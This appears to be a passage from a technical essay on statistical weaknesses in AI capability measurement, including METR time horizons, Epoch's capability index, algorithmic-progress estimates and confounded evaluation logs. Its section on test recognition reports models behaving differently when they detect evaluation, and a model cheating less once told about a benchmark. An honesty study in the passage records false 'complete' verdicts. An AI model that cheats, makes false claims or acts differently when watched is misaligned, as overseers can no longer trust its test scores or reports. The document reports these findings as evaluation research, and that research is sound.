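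Nguyen and Fithian then improved on the common slope by no longer assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with log t. They estimated the shape of the relation from the data, again using one shape for all AI models. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model and gained nothing. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the curves were separate.

The shared curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. The weak-instrument problem reappears in this range because converting an AI model's success rate into minutes means dividing by a slope close to zero, which turns a small error in the success rate into a large error in the horizon. The new method changed the estimates most for the six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original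 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the new and old curves nearly coincide.

A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of general ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizon estimates match the published ones less closely. METR's plot may work better for ranking ability than for measuring it in hours.

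### Other reasons for a shallow slope

Removing the penalty didn't remove every source of shallow slopes. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and one such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the fitted probability of success was 99.9%, but by only 2.3 if it was 90%. These failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others that assume no particular formula. Across the reasonable choices, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

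Noise in the task lengths also flattens the curve, because noise in any explanatory variable attenuates its estimated slope. METR usually times several people and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate instead. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. On the log scale, an estimate has about seven times the noise variance of an average over four people.

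The estimates matter most for the longest tasks. METR's new suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, but only 5 of the 31 have measured human times (METR, 2026). METR is also more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which further inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models.

METR couldn't remove this noise, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more, a method called simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). It created 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and estimated how the horizon grows with the noise. It then extended this trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected figure.

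The correction is very uncertain because it relies on extending a trend beyond the range of the simulations. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ran from no change to an increase of 150%. METR would not rule out a true correction anywhere between 0% and 60%. As a cruder check, it capped every task length at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

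The SIMEX correction was only 6% when all the AI models shared a common slope. Sharing a slope limits how much noise can flatten any one model's curve, so pooling had already prevented much of this flattening.

### The alternatives and the confidence interval

The next table collects the results for Opus 4.6 from METR's note of March 2026. Figures marked "about" follow from METR's percentages.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
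| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| SIMEX, common slope | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only, success capped at 99.5% | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min |

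About 15% of the tasks are public, so their solutions could have leaked into training data. For most AI models, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On two of these, the previous version, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0% and 25%, while Opus 4.6 had 100% on both.

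Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A penalty would not help distinguish this explanation from a leak, since both predict the same scores on the public tasks.

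*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR obtains such intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extrapolating the fitted curve. Because so few long tasks constrain the curve, some resamples will have a shallow slope, and dividing by that slope gives a very long horizon.

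METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally give estimates inside the interval. In the table, only the last row falls outside it, just below the lower limit of 5 hours 18 minutes, but all of the alternatives are below the main estimate. The interval mainly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, whereas noisy task lengths would tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons in any suite built the same way. Reporting 12 hours with a wide interval doesn't show readers that most of METR's alternative analyses give lower estimates.

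*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took into account the people who attempted a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out. This raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would have a larger effect, moving every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

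### Several growth curves fit the same data

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any one AI model's horizon, but a constant growth rate is an assumption.

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from February 2026 tested this assumption. It used an item-response model in which tasks of equal length could differ in difficulty, and it fitted four paths for ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two accelerated, and one levelled off. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The path that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually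 reached it.

A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis covered only recent AI models, and that some of the four paths would probably fit badly with data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve to fit best. When the reanalyst added the older data, the four paths still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible bend in the trend. METR bases its case for exponential growth on AI models from 2019 to March 2025, for which an exponential fitted much better than either linear or hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself.

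The two sides also disagreed about the 80% horizon. If tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, an AI model may have an 80% chance of completing a typical two-hour task but a much lower average success rate over all two-hour tasks. Using the average success rate, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for the strongest AI model it covered, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A statistician working with METR agreed that the average was the right basis for the horizon, but had built another Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's. The statistician guessed that the reanalysis had treated experts' estimates of task length as measurements, so that errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty.

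Choosing between growth curves is a case of weak identification, since measurements of later AI models would eventually distinguish them. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that it was running out of tasks that could measure such models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

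METR published newer evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), so the March figures for Opus 4.6 are useful mainly for showing how the method behaves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that the exponential trend continues for some capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

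According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The shorter doubling time since then could be due to steady acceleration or to a single switch to a faster exponential rate. If the rate is still rising, horizons a few years from now will be far longer than a constant 3.6-month doubling time implies.

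## Ridge in the Epoch Capabilities Index and in estimates of algorithmic progress

METR can express an AI model's ability in hours of human work because people have timed the tasks it uses. Most benchmarks have no timings, and strong models soon score close to 100% on them, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that includes a ridge penalty. Researchers also divide changes in the ECI by an estimated slope to estimate how fast AI algorithms are improving, so the problem of a small denominator arises here too.

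### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They model the score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response theory curve, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

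Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They minimised the squared errors plus an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, but they do not explain that choice or say which parameters the penalty covers. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

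### An ambiguity that a convention can settle

Take a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and a model with a capability of 1.5. The predicted score is σ(2 × 0.5), or 73%. Two changes leave it exactly the same:

- **Rescaling.** Double the slope and halve the capability and the difficulty, which gives σ(4 × 0.25).
- **Shifting.** Add 10 to both the capability and the difficulty, which leaves the gap at 0.5.

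If we make either change for every model and benchmark at once, the predicted scores stay the same. So the zero and unit of the scale are not identified, however many scores we collect.

Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. This choice is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because it doesn't change the ratio of two capability gaps. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

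A ridge penalty on all the parameters would also have produced a single answer, as it does for two identical regressors, by favouring the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Even with an anchor, the penalty is not quite neutral, because the choice of unit affects how much a penalty strength of 0.1 matters. Ho and colleagues tried other anchor benchmarks and found that the estimates changed very little.

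### Benchmarks that are too hard to place

A convention cannot help with a benchmark on which every model does badly. The table compares two possible curves for such a benchmark.

| Model's capability | Slope 4, difficulty 3 | Slope 2, difficulty 3.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 14% |

With 300 questions, chance moves scores this low by about one percentage point, so we cannot tell from the first two models which curve is right. Yet the two difficulties differ by 0.9 units, or more than a year and a half of progress. Identification is weak rather than absent, because we could tell the curves apart by testing the third model once someone built it.

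Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A penalty on the slopes could make this worse. If the first curve is right and fits the first two scores perfectly, switching to the second adds only about 0.00006 to the sum of squared errors but cuts the squared slope from 16 to 4, so even a tiny penalty on the slope would favour the second curve. As with METR's horizons, a shallower slope moves the 50% point further from the data. A penalty on the difficulties would have the opposite effect, so the net effect is hard to predict.

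For its domain-specific indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. This makes the estimates of model capabilities more reliable, but it does not make the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks any easier to estimate.

### How much the penalty matters

Ho and colleagues ran many robustness checks, but they report none that varies the strength of the ridge penalty. Epoch AI's current overview of the index doesn't report such a check either and refers readers to the paper for technical details. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. They also varied the minimum number of scores per model and the shape of the curve, and they compared benchmarks that AI companies report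 with benchmarks that they don't.

Lewis (2026) fitted the model without the penalty in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. With the penalty, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Without it, they are about twice as steep. Lewis thinks the penalty is probably too mild to matter much, but questions whether it belongs in the fit at all, because shrinking slopes towards zero has little theoretical justification and the parameter values are the main object of interest.

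A steeper slope means that a given difference in scores reflects a smaller difference in capability. If nothing else in the fit changed, lowering the newer benchmarks' relative slope from 2 to 1.5 would make the capability gaps measured on them a third larger. Lewis does not report how the models' capabilities changed, so the effect on the growth rate is unknown.

### Whether the units are equal

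Lewis's main objection is that the choice of curve determines the distances between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal gains in capability. With a straight line, the second gain would be about two thirds as large as the first. Ho and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Lewis argues that if each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

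Epoch AI maintains that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian say that the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

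Replies to Lewis's essay mostly accepted the argument. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another pointed out that steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same trend in different units. A third noted that temperature scales had a similar problem, and that engineers deal with it by checking whether a measurement predicts the concrete outcome they need.

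The ranking of the AI models is much more robust than the distances between them. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler statistical model, with the same slope for every task, to a different collection of benchmark results. Its ranking of 74 AI models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI ranking.

The distances matter for judging whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis suggests that the new benchmarks might explain part of this, because many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration. The detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data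 that had none.

### Four capabilities instead of one

A single number also doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about recognising places in images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

A 2026 Bayesian version of the index gives each model four abilities instead of one and adds groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Scores were available for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, so many combinations of abilities and benchmark properties fitted equally well, and repeated runs gave different answers. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and assumed that each new model in a family was likely to improve on the previous one.

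With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. But four runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. The best models had probably passed average people on fluid intelligence in the other six runs, but not in these four.

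The effect of the assumptions is clearest in the fourth ability, legacy question answering. Nobody had tested a frontier model on the eight benchmarks that best define this ability, so the frontier models' positions on it come mainly from the assumptions. The researchers left it out of their forecasts.

### Algorithmic progress as a ratio

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho and colleagues assume that

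C = k log F + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, then log F can fall by Δb/k without any loss of capability. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

exp(Δb/k)

Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168. The ratio is 1.77, and exp(1.77) is about 6, so each year developers need about a sixth of the compute they needed the year before.

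To estimate k, they looked for families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Three of Meta's Llama families had enough data, with four models in each. The table gives the results for each family, then two alternatives that use all the models with known training compute.

| Source of k | k | Δb | Annual compute saving (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
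| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |
| All models, compute only | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |
| All models, compute and date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× (7–40) |

The intervals for the three families are too narrow. They include the uncertainty in Δb but treat each k as exact, even though each comes from only four models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low k for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

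A low k affects the estimate twice. It makes the denominator smaller, and it also makes Δb larger, because compute then explains less of the growth in capability. If frontier capability grows by g a year and log compute by f, then Δb = g − kf, and the annual saving is

exp(g/k − f)

The table implies a g of about 0.61 and an f of about 1.75, so compute grew nearly sixfold a year. With k = 0.168, the formula gives a saving of about 6.6×. Shrinking k by 10% raises this to about 10×, and shrinking it by 20% raises it to about 16×. So a ridge penalty that pulled k towards zero would make k more stable but exaggerate algorithmic progress. Random errors in the compute figures would have a similar effect, since they also pull k towards zero.

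Ho and colleagues apply their penalty earlier, when they estimate the capabilities. If it compressed the whole capability scale evenly, g and k would shrink by the same proportion and the saving would not change. For the same reason, the choice of units does not affect the saving.

Unequal units do matter, however, because k comes from Llama models, most of them well below the frontier, while g comes from the frontier. If a unit at the frontier represented 20% less capability than a unit in the Llama range, the saving would fall from 6.6× to about 3.2×. Ho and colleagues also tried a method that depends much less on equal units, comparing models of nearly the same capability to see how much less compute the newer ones need. But few models are close enough in capability to compare, and the estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year.

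### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Developers have increased training compute every year while also improving their algorithms. If every model followed the trend exactly, capability would grow by kf + Δb a year, and we could estimate only this sum from the data. With the values above, k = 0.35 would mean that compute explains all the growth, while k = 0.12 would mean that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability 28-fold each year. Both would fit equally well. Real models deviate from the trend, so k is weakly identified rather than unidentified. But the models that deviate are often small ones trained on the outputs of larger models, so they are poor evidence of the effect of compute alone.

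A regression on compute alone attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, so k is too high and the saving too low. Adding the release date raises the saving from 2.7× to 20× (last two rows of the table), but Ho and colleagues warn that the split between compute and date is hard to trust when the two are so closely related.

Confounding adds a bias that more models would not remove. Some developers have better algorithms than others at any given time, and if they also use more compute, k comes out too high. The bias can also go the other way. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compared an earlier estimate of the benefit of more training data with experiments that held the algorithms fixed. The earlier estimate was much lower, which suggests that the resulting rate of algorithmic progress was about nine times too high on a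 log scale. If that rate was 3× a year, the corrected rate would be about 1.13×.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) allows for differences between developers and estimates that these can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. It attributes only a 7.5-fold saving in compute to algorithmic improvements that developers share, over a period when frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

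In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review, Ho calls the selection-bias argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The review's estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, all from observing existing models. Ho's best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately

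In an experiment, researchers can choose compute and algorithms independently, so neither one predicts the other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published training recipe and a public dataset typical of that year. They trained small language models from scratch with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

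From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. That is much less than 12.0 × 3.7 = 44, so the two reductions overlap, even though the effects of data and recipes on the scores were close to additive.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) reaches a similar figure from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The competition fixes the data, the approximate model size and the required accuracy, and its records imply a saving of about 1.6× a year from algorithms alone.

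Both figures are far below 6×, but they come from models trained with less than a millionth of the compute of the largest ones in Ho and colleagues' data. Some innovations save more as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to the Epoch AI review, the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the researchers extrapolated to frontier scale, two innovations whose savings grow with compute accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. This extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, so it is far less certain than the measurements.

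If the extrapolation is right, better algorithms raise k as well as b, and no estimate of k can correct the equation C = k log F + b. Part of the measured saving would then exist only because developers also increased compute. Training old recipes with today's frontier budgets would measure this directly, but each run would cost about as much as training a new frontier model.

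## Confounded AI evaluations and what randomised data adds

Researchers who train their own small models can vary compute and algorithms independently, but evaluators of finished models rarely can. They usually don't know what a developer trained on, they have to choose one test design, and in usage logs they see each model only with the people who chose it. Any of these can shift a score, and running more trials will not reduce the shift.

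### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a benchmark score without leaking any answers, by training on the kind of task the benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 base models, meaning models without chat training. They fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices, and 0 for older ones. At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

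Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The estimated lead θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. Models moved 7.7 places on average in the GSM8K rankings, and 21 at most.

Two checks support their explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models gained a similar lead over untreated ones, and the same adjustment removed that lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. So the newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

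A ridge penalty on θ would also have reduced the lead, but by an amount set by λ and the number of models, which are unrelated to the difference in how much the developers practised. The extra training removes that difference. Whether to remove it depends on the question being asked. A customer whose work resembles GSM8K benefits from the 19 points, while someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway mostly does not.

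The adjustment also depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset used for fine-tuning. Their alternative needs only one labelled example, after which the model practises on the benchmark's own questions, treating its most common answer as correct. On maths benchmarks, this nearly eliminated fine-tuned models' average lead of 27 points over their base model. Models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so some of the reported gains seem real.

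### Changing the test and keeping the model

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, held the model fixed and changed the test. ("Instrument" here means a measuring device, not an instrumental variable.) The language model GLM-5.2 played a text adventure and eventually had to declare the status of its quest. The game ended automatically when the player completed the quest, so any declaration of "complete" was false.

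One version of the game accepted only the verdicts "complete" and "unreachable". A later version added "incomplete". GLM-5.2 played the same four worlds ten times in each version.

| Outcome | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 22 | 7 |
| Unreachable | 16 | 0 |
| Incomplete | Not available | 28 |
| Ran out of budget | 2 | 5 |

An evaluator would report that the model makes a strong claim in 95% of games with the first version and in 18% with the second. A thousand more games would narrow the interval around either figure without showing which one describes the model better, and perhaps neither does. The first version gave the model no way to express doubt. In the second, "incomplete" could never count as wrong, so the model may have chosen it because it was safe, though Bronder does not settle this.

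Adding one sentence that told the player what counts as winning cut false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58, partly because fewer games reached a verdict. In another game, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded a halt with the verdict "complete". These results come from one model playing one kind of game, and Bronder does not expect effects of the same size elsewhere.

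### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families, with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for GPT-5.4.

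This measurement has its own confounder, which is the model that wrote each transcript. The real-use transcripts came from several models, and differences between those models explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues warn that such effects can be larger than the differences between the models under test, and they recommend using transcripts from the same family as the model being questioned.

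Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so their outputs are a poor guide to whether they have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) analysed 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on an honesty benchmark and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Li and colleagues also review studies in which altering internal signals of test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour, so recognition can be a cause of good scores.

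The bias could be large. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 about the benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If recognising a test had the same effect on a model, and the model recognised half of its tests, its measured rate would average 20.5%, however many runs the evaluator did.

An evaluation score can still apply to real use even if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If a task that looks like a test also occurs in real use, it will raise the same suspicion there, so the score still applies. The case study therefore uses transcripts of real deployments for comparison.

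### When users choose the model

Usage logs record real use rather than artificial tests, but users choose their model. Suppose half of a summarisation service's readers are lenient and half are strict, and the service doesn't know which are which. Model A writes a short summary 90% of the time and a long one otherwise, and model B does the opposite. Lenient readers rate short summaries 0.8 and long ones 0.9, while strict readers rate them 0.4 and 0.5. Both groups prefer long summaries, but 80% of lenient readers choose A and 80% of strict readers choose B.

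| | Average score in the logs | Average if everyone used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Model B | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The logs favour A by 0.16, although B is better by 0.08.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to recover the right-hand column. Their causal graph has five variables. X is the prompt and any other recorded context, U is the user's unobserved state, A is the chosen model, M is the output, and Y is the score. U is a confounder because it affects both A and Y. A affects Y only through M, and once X and A are fixed, U has no effect on M.

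They combine three sources of data:

- a large log of prompts, choices, outputs and scores
- a small experiment in which chance decides which model answers
- a replay tool that runs any candidate model again on a stored prompt, which gives new outputs but no user scores

The argument needs five assumptions. The last column gives examples of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible failure |
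| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomisation | In the experiment, the model a user gets is unrelated to U | Users switch back to their favourite |
| Valid replay | Replay gives each output as often as live use would, and no outputs that the experiment could not produce | The live model had a memory that replay lacks |
| Stable scoring | The same user scores the same output alike in the logs, in the experiment and after a change of model | People rate more carefully in a study |
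| No hidden route to the output | Given the prompt and the model, the output is unrelated to U | A long conversation, in which earlier reactions shape later answers |
| Same prompts | The experiment has the mix of prompts that the evaluator cares about | Users keep some tasks out, as METR's developers did |

### Why the experiment and replay are enough

Let s(x, m, u) be the average score that users in state u give to output m on prompt x. By the stable-scoring assumption, s is the same in every setting.

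In the experiment, the choice of model reveals nothing about the user, and given the model, neither does the output. The people who see output m are therefore an ordinary mix of the people who send prompt x, and the average experimental score for that output is

r(x, m) = Σ P(u | x) s(x, m, u), summed over u

This step fails in the logs because an output indicates which model probably wrote it, and therefore what kind of person probably chose that model. In the example's logs, short summaries average 0.70 and long ones 0.60 because lenient readers receive most of the short ones. The experiment reverses the order, with short summaries averaging 0.6 and long ones 0.7.

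Now suppose everyone used model a. Output m would appear with probability p(m | x, a), which replay supplies, and its readers would again be the ordinary mix. So

value of model a on prompt x = Σ p(m | x, a) r(x, m), summed over m

Averaging over the experiment's prompts gives the model's overall value. In the example, model A's value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.61 and model B's is 0.69, as in the table. The formula doesn't use the logs, so their confounding doesn't affect the result. Jin and Syrgkanis use the logs only afterwards, to reduce the error of the estimates.

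This proof relies mostly on randomisation. For a model that took part in the experiment, the plain average of its experimental scores is unbiased even without replay or the assumption about hidden routes. Replay adds precision because it uses all the models' scores to estimate the common scoring rule r. If an experiment has 20 models and 20 scores, each model has only about one score of its own, but all 20 help to estimate r. The theorem does not extend to models left out of the experiment.

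### Six ways to use the logs

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators of the scoring rule, all forms of ridge regression on features of the text. They judge each estimator by its regret, which is the average score lost by choosing the model it rates highest for each prompt instead of the best choice.

The first test used real articles and summaries but artificial scores, so the true values were known. Its 24 settings combined 2,000 or 20,000 log entries, 20 or 100 randomised scores, and six strengths of confounding. The second test had 48 settings and used 48 news articles, 20 summarisation systems and scores from a language model. Excess regret is the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in each setting.

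| Estimator | Use of the logs | Artificial scores: settings won | Summaries: average rank | Summaries: excess regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXP-Only | None | 5 | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the rule to log scores alone | 4 | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of outputs, then fits the experiment | 0 | 5.62 | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Fits the logs, then corrects the fit with the experiment | 2 | 3.21 | 7.9% |
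| CVCI | Pools both datasets, with a weight chosen on the experiment | 12 | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the logs, then pools both datasets to model the remaining error | 1 | 4.40 | 24.0% |

CVCI performed best overall, but no method was best in every setting. With artificial scores, 20,000 log entries and only 20 randomised scores, CVCI performed best at all six strengths of confounding. With 100 randomised scores, EXP-Only performed best at five of the six.

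EXP-Only ignores the logs, so its regret is the same with 2,000 entries as with 20,000. In those same five settings, a log-based method had lower regret than EXP-Only with 2,000 entries. The best log-based method therefore did slightly worse with ten times as many confounded logs, although the winning margins were all below 0.002.

The logs were also of limited help with the summaries. With 2,000 log entries and the simpler of two scoring formulas, CVCI had a regret of 0.0128 whether it had 20 randomised scores or 200. EXP-Only's regret fell from 0.0170 with 20 scores to 0.0121 with 200, which was lower than CVCI's. Each run tested only about ten articles, so the results are averages over 30 runs.

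The third test used software patches for real programming issues and varied the definition of a good patch. When the score counted only a patch's size, locality and focus, Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. When the score gave full weight to working fixes, its regret was 0.0415 higher. The compact description came from patch statistics, which contain little information about whether a patch works. Under 20 of the 25 definitions, the two best methods' regrets differed by less than 0.0015.

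Jin and Syrgkanis constructed the logs and experiments in all three tests and chose the strength of the confounding. The results therefore show how the estimators perform under confounding, but not how much confounding real logs contain.

### Shrinking towards the biased estimate

When the log model and the true scoring rule are both linear in the same features, Grounded with its full correction is a ridge regression with a new target:

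(Ψ′Ψ + λI)⁻¹(Ψ′Y + λβ_log)

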